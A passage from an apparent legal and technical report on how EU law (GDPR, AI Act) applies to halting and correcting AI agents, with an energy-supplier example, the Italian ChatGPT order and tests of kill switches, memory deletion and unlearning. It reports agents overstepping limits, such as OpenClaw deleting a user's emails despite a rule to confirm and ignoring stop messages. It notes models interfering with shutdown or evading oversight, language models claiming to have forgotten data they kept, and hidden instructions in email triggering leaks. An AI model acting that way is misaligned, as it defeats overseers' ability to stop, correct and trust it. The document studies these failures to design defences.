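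The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people in one of the Act's listed areas of use, deployers must tell those people that it is being used. In some cases the Act also gives people a right to an explanation.

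The deployer's duty to keep logs covers only logs under its control. If the software company hosts the agent and stores the logs, the energy supplier may have nothing to show an auditor. The supplier would need a contractual right to the logs.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Reed and colleagues consider this duty absolute, whereas most of the other duties only require care. One false entry might not trigger it, but a pattern of wrongful referrals could.

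This gives suppliers an incentive to monitor less, because a supplier that hardly monitors its agent will rarely have reason to suspend it. Reed and colleagues warn that careful monitoring produces the evidence that makes an organisation liable, so some will prefer not to know. A usable requirement would therefore have to specify monitoring as well as suspension, for instance by having the supplier check a fixed sample of referrals each week.

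Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that the supervising employee can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. Article 26 offers some protection by requiring that overseers be given authority and support. A clerk who can only watch referrals go out does not have that authority.

### The new dates

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Most of those rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The reasons for the postponement included late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

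| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in a listed area, such as recruitment or credit assessment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products or their safety components, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A software company could put an agent on the market in November 2027 and still sell it to other suppliers in 2029 without a stop function, as long as it does not change the design significantly. Few companies will want to leave an agent unchanged for that long. Replacing its language model could well count as a significant change, though this is unclear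 from the amendment.

The amendment also divides supervision. If one company or group develops both the agent and its general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the provider, with some exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for deployers outside that group. The data protection authority keeps its powers because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so a single faulty referral could concern three authorities. To help with this overlap, the European Union lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally.

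### Why many agents are not high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system by its use, so two agents built on the same technology can be subject to very different rules. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens job applications, which is high-risk, with one that summarises meeting notes, which is subject only to transparency rules. They say that only the transparency rules apply to customer service agents too, unless the agent feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

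The energy supplier's agent may be high-risk, because assessing creditworthiness is one of the listed uses. If the agent estimates how likely the customer is to pay, it is probably high-risk. If it only applies the supplier's instruction to refuse anyone two months behind, the supplier has a reasonable argument that it does not assess creditworthiness. Article 14 would apply only in the first case, although the customer would suffer the same harm in both.

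Under certain conditions, a system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Its provider must document the assessment that it poses no such risk and register the system. The amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that certification bodies may be competent to assess, but this does not make an agent high-risk.

A deployer can also move a system into the class by changing its purpose. Suppose the software company sold the agent to answer questions about tariffs and meter readings, and the energy supplier decided to use it to assess customers' credit. Under Article 25, the energy supplier would become the provider and take on the design duties, probably without access to the code. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaching two related duties, one of which requires component suppliers to assist the provider. That gives the energy supplier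 some leverage, but it would do better to ask for the stop function before changing the agent's purpose.

### Standards and the Cyber Resilience Act

European standards should eventually make "effective" oversight easier to test. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the corresponding requirement. The most relevant standard here, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

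Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public consultation. CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the programme in the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to shorten the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. Without the standard, providers have to decide for themselves what counts as an effective stop, and auditors have no agreed test.

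Because the draft standard is confidential, Nannini and colleagues use the law to infer what the standard would have to address. They argue that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when an agent can do something irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. In such cases they want confirmation before the action, a way to undo it where possible, and limits on the agent's autonomy that the deployer can adjust. They also want controls outside the model, because training can reward a model for evading oversight, and the model may then do so despite its instructions. These demands are sensible, but the finished standard may differ.

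The international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also a draft and will offer only guidance. According to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That assumption fits an agent that drafts a refusal for a clerk to review better than it fits one that passes work to several sub-agents.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, covers standalone software whether or not the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. It can require protection against unauthorised access, manipulation and disruption. A weakness that lets an attacker take over the supplier's agent through instructions hidden in an email could fall under this law.

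The Cyber Resilience Act would not cover the energy customer's problem, because the agent made a mistake in normal operation and was not attacked. The Act cannot require that a product avoid harming people in that way. Complying with it also does not prove that human oversight works. Under the AI Act, compliance can count towards the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, but not towards the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

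Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law sets general safety requirements in advance for agents that are not high-risk and not part of a physical product. They think the general law on consumer product safety probably does not cover pure software. This leaves a gap for an agent that trades electricity. The gap is narrower for an agent that handles personal data, because the GDPR requires the controller to build in data protection from the start.

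### Who can invoke the duty?

Both laws are meant to protect people outside the organisation. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's standard on quality management for AI covers risks to these people, whereas its best-known international counterpart covers risks to the organisation itself.

The laws differ more in who can trigger the protection. Under the GDPR, the energy customer can dispute the entry, and the supplier must respond. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the stop button to the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The customer can report a problem to them, but the article gives her no right to have them press the button.

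Each approach misses cases that the other would catch. A right does little for a customer who doesn't know that the agent recorded her as in arrears, while an attentive overseer might notice the error without a complaint. But an overseer who watches for unusual activity would probably miss a single false entry that looks like the correct ones. A supplier should therefore connect the two, so that a customer's complaint reaches someone who can halt her referral.

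### Is existing law enough?

Legal scholars disagree about how well these laws suit agents. Nannini and colleagues mostly work within them. They advise providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also argue that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the market if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. In April 2026 they described this as the current legal position, but the rules they rely on will not apply before December 2027.

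Reed and colleagues believe that the basic regulatory tools still work but need changes. They want AI suppliers brought under the rules that govern their customers, and systems supervised while they run, almost certainly with the help of other AI systems. As a provisional standard, they suggest an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard would be hard to apply to speed, because a clerk who made the same mistake with the customer's account might have taken a day to refer her, leaving time for someone to notice.

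They also criticise the AI Act for encouraging box-ticking, since an authority can verify that a company completed a document without learning whether the system is safe. The same criticism could apply to any attempt to write checkable obligations for agents. The best answer is to test the result. An auditor learns more by pressing the stop button and checking whether referrals still go out than by reading the oversight policy.

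*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is the most critical. It argues that the AI Act assumes clear system boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles, and that agents strain all these assumptions. It opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them and offered to deliver products in person. The example shows how an agent can fail over a series of actions, but the failures mainly harmed the company running the experiment, so the example is of little help in judging how the law protects outsiders.

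Gardhouse and colleagues' stronger argument is that responsibility is fragmented across many companies, a problem they doubt can be solved by requiring providers to disclose information. They also think that occasional monitoring does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do, and conclude that policymakers need to change course soon.

The two groups disagree partly because they address different questions. Reed and colleagues are convincing on who must answer to the energy customer, because the GDPR already points to the supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues have the better case on whether the supplier will be able to meet its obligations to her. Suppose the software company sells an agent that the supplier runs on its own servers. The company may never process personal data, in which case it is neither a controller nor a processor. If the agent is also not high-risk, Article 14 of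 the AI Act does not apply. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would then require the company to deliver an agent that the supplier can stop or correct, so the supplier would have to insist on that before buying.

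## Can a running agent be halted on demand?

A supplier that insists on being able to stop an agent also has to specify how much should stop. The GDPR provides four grounds for halting processing, each covering a different amount.

The customer herself can use three of them. Under Article 18, she can have the disputed arrears restricted while the supplier checks them. Under Article 21, she can object to processing that rests on the supplier's legitimate interests, such as scoring customers by how likely they are to switch to a competitor. The supplier must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh hers, and she can have the data restricted while those grounds are assessed. Halting first is the right order because an agent can act faster than lawyers can settle the objection. If she objects to direct marketing, the supplier must stop whatever its grounds.

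Withdrawing consent under Article 7 stops only the processing that rested on consent, and the supplier's earlier processing stays lawful. If the customer had agreed to notes about illness in her household, the agent would have to stop using those notes but could go on billing her. *Agent-Based Artificial Intelligence from a Data Protection Perspective* (2026), a translation of the AEPD's guidelines, adds that people must be able to withdraw consent even where an agent's chain of steps draws on data from several organisations. The withdrawal would have to reach each service in the chain.

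The fourth ground is an order from a supervisory authority. Article 58 lets an authority limit processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it.

### The Italian order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order.

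*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes how the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop all processing through ChatGPT that concerned people in Italy. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done. The Garante found that OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected and had no proper legal basis for training on the data. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people and had no check on users' ages.

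The Garante announced the ban on 31 March. ChatGPT stayed available in Italy until that evening, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced its withdrawal, according to casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*. htxt.co.za dates the block to 1 April. OpenAI refused connections from Italy and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March. Users could bypass the block with a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from.

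The order protected people in Italy, whoever was using ChatGPT, but the block shut out only users in Italy. Someone in Paris could presumably still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan. Similarly, locking users out of the energy supplier's agent would not stop it from processing the customer's data.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company then asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions and suspended the halt from the day OpenAI met the first seven, due by 30 April. These included an information notice, an age check and a new legal basis for training on users' data. OpenAI also had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, tools to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected. Where correction was technically impossible, OpenAI could delete the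 data. The other two conditions were a media campaign by 15 May, its content agreed with the Garante, and a plan for stricter age verification by 31 May.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April and said it had met the demands (Fortune, 2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records problems with two of them. OpenAI had replied that it was still researching correction, and it pointed people to an email address and the form for objections and deletion. For the campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which protested three days later.

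In that 2024 decision, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches, including the failed campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company active in several member states deals mainly with the authority where it has its main EU office. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority once that authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement against AI products at launch.

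The annulment applied to the fine, not to the 2023 halt. The halt order worked within about two days, but ChatGPT had already been public for four months. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages the risks of autonomous AI effectively. The Italian case supports them on speed, though an order can still end something that would otherwise go on for years. The Garante used this power again early in 2025, when it limited the processing of Italian users' data by two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante (2026)).

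### One customer, one tool or every agent

The DSK's catalogue already calls for the ability to switch off individual functions. The energy supplier may need to halt something smaller or larger than a single function.

| What stops | A typical reason | How the supplier could do it | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of one person's data | She disputes an entry, objects or withdraws consent | A flag on her record that the software checks before each action | Service to everyone else |
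| One tool | An authority forbids referrals by the agent | Switch off the referral tool or revoke its key | Answers to customers' emails |
| One task | A clerk notices that a referral under way is wrong | Cancel the task, its sub-agents and its queued jobs | The agent's other tasks |
| One agent | The agent behaves erratically | Revoke all its keys and end its process | Other agents and the staff |
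| All agents | The model they share turns out to be faulty | A central stop that every agent obeys | Work done by staff |

Data protection mostly requires the narrow halts. The customer's three rights all concern data about her, and often only one use of that data. Authorities can order broader halts, but even the Garante's drastic measure covered only one service in one country.

A single stop button is nearly useless for these rights because it halts the whole agent. Suppose the supplier has 100,000 customers and one in a thousand disputes an entry each month. The supplier would have to switch the agent off about three times a day, and every other customer would have to wait for an answer each time. In practice, it would leave the agent running and deal with the dispute later.

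Some agent software already offers finer control. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system for running agents that lets a user or the surrounding program cancel a turn of the conversation, a single tool call or a background sub-agent. None of these controls tracks one person's data across tasks, so the supplier would have to build that tracking itself. The DSK's module on restriction already calls for systems to recognise flagged data before any automated processing begins.

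Identifying the person is the hard part. Software can compare the customer number on a referral form with the list of flagged customers, but an ordinary email to the collection agency may describe a customer without naming her. A wider halt is a reasonable substitute when the narrow one can't be trusted. Until the supplier can catch such emails, it should block the agent from writing free text to outside companies.

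### Why asking the agent to stop is not enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting her emails anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The OECD entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. CIANum appears to cite this case in proposing an emergency stop.

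Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during "compaction", which shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can handle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Her rule about confirming was part of that conversation, so the software could drop it. Her commands to stop were apparently also sent as messages to the agent. The account rests mostly on her posts, which do not explain why those commands failed. But a block outside the model on the delete function would have worked whether or not the agent retained its instructions.

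*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a way to measure how agents respond to such messages. An agent had to check a server's health by running commands of its choice. After its first or second command, the researchers delivered a halt notice, in one version by adding it to the command's output. They counted how many more commands the agent ran and noted whether it mentioned the halt. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are far behind current models, so the method is now more useful than the scores. A good score from a newer model would still show only that it usually cooperates. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

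### Stopping it from outside

The simplest external control is a flag that the software running the tools checks before each call. If the flag is set, the call does not start. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around the model, compares two versions. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can still start if someone sets the flag just after the check. Checking before every tool start and every new request to the model prevents this but requires more checks.

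A stop also has to withdraw any open approval requests. Otherwise a clerk could approve a referral tomorrow that a colleague stopped today. The check should also "fail closed", meaning that no call starts if the software cannot read the flag. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends this after testing a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a breaker that detects repetitive loops.

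Revoking the agent's credentials is another way to stop it from outside, but the agent may have passed some of its authority to sub-agents with their own keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, and that business partners' systems should refuse all of them. The collection agency would then reject a referral from a sub-agent that was still running. The agency would have to install a check for revoked credentials, and the check works only once the revocation has reached the agency or the credential has expired.

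Work that the agent has already handed over is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how an operator could see every sign that a stop had succeeded while the work still went ahead. In a version for the energy supplier, the agent places the customer's referral in an overnight queue. A clerk cancels the task and receives a confirmation, then revokes the agent's key and sees its process end. At two in the morning, the queue still sends the referral, because it accepted the job before the stop and no longer needs the agent or its key.

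Zhu and Wang propose putting a block at every service that can still carry out an action and having each service account for the jobs it accepted before the block. The stop counts as complete only when all the accounts are consistent with each other. If a service does not answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority centrally. It was rejected in the runs that also blocked it at the receiving service. The tests were small and involved no real outside companies, and the method would not work with a company that offers no way to query or block its queue.

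They also warn against stopping too much. Suppose one sub-agent prepares debt files for both the payment plan agent and a clerk, and the payment plan agent is halted. Stopping the sub-agent too would interrupt the clerk's legitimate work, but leaving it alone could let the halted agent's referral continue under the clerk's authority. The sub-agent should keep running only for jobs that the clerk's authority covers on its own.

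A halt can also leave a task half done. The agent might have marked the customer's account as "with collectors" and be about to send the file when the stop command arrives. If the software kills the process at once, the billing system contains another false statement about her. If it lets the agent finish, the file goes out. The safe state here is that no file leaves, the account shows an interrupted referral, and a clerk receives the case. For a refund, it may be safer to let a transfer finish once it has started, so that nobody pays it twice. The supplier has to define the safe state for each tool in advance, because the clerk at the stop button won't have time to work it out.

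If someone restarts the agent, it also needs an accurate account of the interruption. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found a case where stopping the agent closed an open approval request, and the model received this as a denial. The model would then treat the request as one that a person had considered and refused.

### Does "cancelled" mean cancelled?

Developers rarely build all this themselves. They use frameworks, ready-made software for running agents, and most frameworks include functions for approving, cancelling and timing out. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them, including LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, to see whether an action could still take effect while a run was paused, or after the operator had seen that the run was cancelled or timed out. None of the six passed every test.

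The most common failure occurs when an agent takes two actions in the same step. Say it asks a clerk to approve referring a customer's case to debt collectors and also emails the customer that the case is being referred. The framework pauses the referral but not the email, so by the time the clerk rejects the referral, the customer has already read the email. Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that let a person approve actions beforehand. The sixth only offers review afterwards. In some frameworks, a tool that was already running finished its work after the operator had seen "cancelled".

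Khan found these faults with small scripts that used no AI model, which shows that the frameworks caused them. In tests with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, and the leak happened every time a model planned the two actions together. In more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the leak did not occur. Hidden instructions in the agent's input could still trigger it reliably. For the energy supplier, the leak is therefore probably rare on an ordinary day, but the agent reads emails from strangers, who could trigger it deliberately.

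Khan also collected 13 public incidents, which support the findings on cancelled runs and on actions that a framework repeats when it resumes. Thirteen is a minimum, since most companies do not publish such failures.

To fix this, Khan built a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked every failure found in the tests and added only about a millisecond per change, so speed is a weak reason to leave it out. The gate works only if the agent has no way around it, such as direct access to an ordinary email account.

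### How many actions follow a stop?

Suppose the supplier's agent takes 4 actions a minute and uses credentials that are valid for 15 minutes. Some services accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. For these services, revocation only prevents the agent from getting a new credential. In the worst case, the agent renewed its credential just before the stop and can continue for the full 15 minutes, taking 15 × 4 = 60 further actions.

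In general:

further actions ≤ actions per minute × minutes until the block takes effect + actions already in flight

An action is in flight if it started before the block and has not finished. An agent that does one thing at a time has at most one action in flight, while an agent that calls five tools in parallel can have five.

| What the stop does | Longest delay | Further actions at 4 a minute |
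|---|---|---|
| Blocks renewal of a credential issued just before the stop | 15 minutes | Up to 60 |
| Blocks renewal halfway through the credential's life | 7.5 minutes | Up to 30 |
| Blocks renewal, with credentials valid for only 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Up to 20 |
| Sets a flag that the software checks before every call | Practically none | Only those already in flight |

The first three rows apply only if nothing else stops the agent, and they exclude actions already in progress when the credential expires. Shorter-lived credentials reduce the damage but put more load on the system that issues them. Checking before each call reduces the damage much more, if the check covers every call and nothing is waiting in a queue.

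These figures start when someone gives the order to stop, but the customer's wait starts when she writes to ask for it. If she emails at six in the evening and a clerk opens the message at eight the next morning, the agent has had 14 hours, enough for 3,360 actions. Most of them would concern other people, but one could be her referral. Even an AI company can be slow to stop an agent. The delay Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* would allow 600 actions at this pace.

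The supplier could save most of that time by having each complaint automatically set the flag on the customer's record. This would also give extra time to people who simply do not want to pay, but that seems acceptable because the flag affects only one account and a clerk can remove it the next morning. Stopping the whole agent for every complaint would be far too disruptive.

An auditor can measure the time to stop, which runs from the stop order to the last action that takes effect, and the number of actions that take effect after the order. Both measures are necessary because the overnight queue produces only one late action but may take eight hours to do so, while a faster agent could complete hundreds of actions within a few seconds. The type of action also matters, since sixty meter lookups do little harm and one referral can do a lot. The supplier could allow a few late lookups but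 no late referrals.

To test this, the auditor could give an agent a set of dummy accounts, wait until it has parallel calls and a sub-agent running and a job queued, and then press stop. The auditor should count any actions that follow at the receiving end, for example at a dummy collection agency, because the agent's own log may omit what happened after its process ended. The auditor also has to keep watching for longer than the longest scheduled delay, since a ten-minute test would miss jobs queued to run overnight.

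One successful run does not prove much, because these faults often depend on timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a stop test that failed once in ten runs, and no one could find the cause. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, an auditor needs 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

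## Can what an agent has stored or done be corrected?

Halting the agent does not undo what it has already stored or done. The energy customer's record still shows arrears she never had, and the collection agency may already have her file. The false entry could be in six places, and each needs a different correction.

| Place | Rectification | Erasure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing database | Change the field or post a correcting entry | Delete the entry once no law requires keeping it | Look up the account, then again after restoring a backup |
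| Agent memory | Replace the note and every summary based on it | Delete the same items | Search the stored text and question the agent in a new session |
| Search index | Recompute the index entry from the corrected text | Remove the entry and rebuild the index file | Search for customers in arrears |
| Logs | Keep the line, add a correction and bar the agent from using the line | Delete or mask it when the retention period ends | Rebuild the memory from the logs on a test system |
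| Model weights, if customer data went into training | Retrain on corrected data, with filters in the meantime | Retrain without the data, or prove that unlearning worked | Check whether anyone can still tell that the data were in the training set |
| Collection agency's files | Tell the agency, which corrects its own copy | Tell the agency, which deletes its own copy | Ask the agency for confirmation |

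The billing database is the easiest case, and module 61 on rectification already covers it. The search index is easier to overlook, because agents often find their notes through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If a clerk corrects the note but nobody recomputes its embedding, a search for customers in arrears may still find her. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares five ways of deleting a record. One removes only the raw text, while another also recomputes the embeddings and rewrites the affected summaries. An auditor could check which of these steps a supplier's deletion includes.

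### Asking the agent to forget

Telling an agent to correct its memory rarely works. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserted 135 requests to forget something into 50 long synthetic dialogues. Each dialogue had a matching version without the requests, so a system got no credit for "forgetting" a fact it had never stored. The paper tested six memory systems, and a setup that kept the whole dialogue in the model's context, each with up to three language models. No combination passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

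The pass mark was strict because a system had to withhold the fact even under trick questions, keep unrelated facts and still learn new ones. But the results on direct questions were also poor. The best score was 53.6%, and the memory system Mem0 scored 8.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. In most systems, the request to forget never changed the store. One system saved the request as another message. LangMem did delete facts, but it also removed some that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a street address.

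Corrections seemed to work better at first, but they left the old value in place. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but no system withstood more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract the old one. The energy supplier's agent could therefore tell a clerk that the customer owes nothing, then find the old note when it decides on her payment plan.

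Newer models may follow requests to delete stored information more reliably, but they cannot delete from a store that has no delete function. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language models failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it, so an agent's own confirmation is not good evidence of deletion. The supplier should make corrections through the software that manages the memory, and an auditor should check them there.

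### Notes based on other notes

Even a working delete function can miss information derived from the deleted entry, because agents write notes from other notes. The supplier's agent might have included the false arrears in a summary of the customer's payment history, then used that summary to label the customer an "unreliable payer".

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model an invented secret, stored a summary that repeated it and then deleted the original record. When asked one direct question, the model revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The first result is unsurprising because the summary still contained the secret. But three different models also reassembled the secret in 62% to 99% of cases when the memory held its three parts separately, along with a rule for joining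 them.

Recovery fell to zero once the software also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record. This worked because the software had a complete list of the records each summary used, which few real systems are likely to have.

An auditor could borrow the comparison with unexposed agents by setting up two dummy accounts, one with false arrears that the supplier then corrects and one that never had arrears. If the agent treats the accounts differently, some trace of the error has probably survived. The auditor would also need to read the agent's full replies, because in some of Saleh and colleagues' tests the official score was zero when about three quarters of the replies contained the secret, but in the wrong format.

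Leftover conclusions also make later answers worse. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a fact but kept an outdated conclusion drawn from the original version. The agents answered 90.7% of 462 later questions correctly with the conclusion still stored, and 99.6% after the researchers removed it.

When a stored fact is corrected, a supplier does not always have to redo every conclusion that rests on it. Suppose the agent noted that a clerk should review the customer's account because she was in arrears and her direct debit had failed, either of which would be reason enough. If she was not in arrears but the direct debit did fail, the conclusion is still correct. Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the conclusions resting on a corrected fact needed repair. They had a language model record only the facts that materially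 supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these records included about half of the links, but following the recorded links still found at least 95% of the wrong conclusions.

This shortcut works better for rectification than for erasure. The advice to review the account may still be right, but a note that gives both reasons contains the false information about arrears.

For erasure, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, take the opposite approach and treat a note as derived from everything in the model's context when it was written. Their system, Linera, encrypts each note with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes every note derived from that source unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In their tests with the largest model, an attacker with all the files and current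 keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera.

This also deletes notes that did not need to be deleted. If a note draws on f messages and the system deletes a random share p of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. Deleting 1% of messages should therefore delete about 4% of notes that draw on four messages each, since 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04, but about 63% of notes that draw on a hundred. The researchers measured 3.8% for notes written from four messages at a time and 73% for summaries of whole sessions. The supplier therefore has good reason to keep notes short and separate for each customer. Otherwise, erasing one customer's data could delete the notes on many others.

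Linera cannot reach copies that left the system before the request, such as the collection agency's, and it does not cover another message that repeats the same fact.

### How a corrected error comes back

An agent can also recreate the false note after it has been deleted. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report by the Kicker Research Team on a personal health assistant, describes a test in which the team deleted an itinerary entry from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After eleven minutes without activity, an entry reappeared because the original conversation was still available. The software has a more thorough deletion function that also clears summaries and cancels background jobs, but the team did not use it in this test.

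If a clerk deletes the note about the energy customer on Monday, the agent could read its old logs overnight and conclude again that she is in arrears. This would be like restoring an old backup, but it would happen automatically.

Deleted text can also survive in less obvious places. Ameur and colleagues read mem0's code and found that its delete operation writes the old text into a history table. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that deletion in ChatGPT works separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps.

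Work in progress has the same problem. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting a stored record had no effect while the value remained in the agent's summary, plan and cache. In one set of tests, 98% of the leaks passed through the details the agent gave its tools. The false arrears could therefore still end up on a referral form after a clerk has deleted the note. Rerunning only the steps that depended on the deleted value stopped the leaks, and the model reprocessed about a ninth as much text as in a full restart.

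To keep corrected errors from returning, the supplier needs a list of corrections that the software checks whenever it writes memory from old material. When someone deletes a conversation, the system in *Stashbird* (2026) also takes the sensible precaution of withdrawing the affected summaries from searches until it has written new ones.

An auditor should test a correction immediately and again after the longest background job has run. The auditor should also mark the answers strictly. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, fails an agent that gives the old and new values together, or that reveals a deleted value while saying it was deleted. An agent that answers "She is no longer in arrears" should also fail, because this implies that she once was.

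### Why model weights are the hard case

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They matter here only if someone trained the model on customer data, for instance if the software company used the supplier's emails to improve its product. The weights have no arrears field to edit, because what the model learned from one email is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes.

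The cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without the email, but the DSK notes that training often takes months. It therefore recommends choosing models that developers can retrain more quickly, if those models perform well enough. The alternative is machine unlearning, which is further training intended to remove the information. The DSK demands proof that the unlearning succeeded, so the developer has to show that nobody can still identify the data as part of the training set.

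Most methods probably fail this condition. Shi and colleagues' *MUSE* (2025) tested eight of them on models with seven billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. *MemLeak* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which most methods pass tests of memorisation but fail membership inference tests. These check whether particular data were in the training set, which is very close to the DSK's condition.

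Unlearned information can also return. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods meant to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Compressing the weights to four bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. *MemLeak* cites research in which rephrased questions recovered unlearned information, and other work in which unlearning damaged related knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

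According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), unlearning creates another risk because someone who can query the model both before and after it can infer more about who was in the training data than someone who can query only the original. Auditors can use the same comparison, and a method called TAPE does so to check whether unlearning worked. Even if unlearning gives a result equivalent to retraining, deleted values can still be inferred when people's deletion requests depend on what earlier versions of the model revealed.

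The supplier can avoid most of this by not letting anyone train a model on customer records. Such training is unnecessary because the agent can look up who is in arrears.

### Filters and complaints about chatbots

An output filter blocks or replaces certain statements before anyone sees them. It can take effect within minutes, so it is useful while a developer works on a better fix.

But filters can miss what they are meant to block. *Forgetting Without Restarting* tested a control that kept a value out of identifier fields, and the value still leaked through free text in 92% to 100% of cases. If a filter on the agent's replies only hid the reason for the energy customer's refusal, the agent could still refuse her plan because of the false arrears, and she would find it harder to learn why.

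People have already complained to authorities about false statements by chatbots. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the case to the Irish authority, where it was still open in March 2025.

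That month, noyb filed a second complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children, mixing in true details about his family. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer repeated the story. But noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model, which is hard to check from outside.

In the Austrian case, as in the earlier Italian one, OpenAI could offer to suppress or delete information but not to correct individual facts in the model.

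### Should an equivalent be enough?

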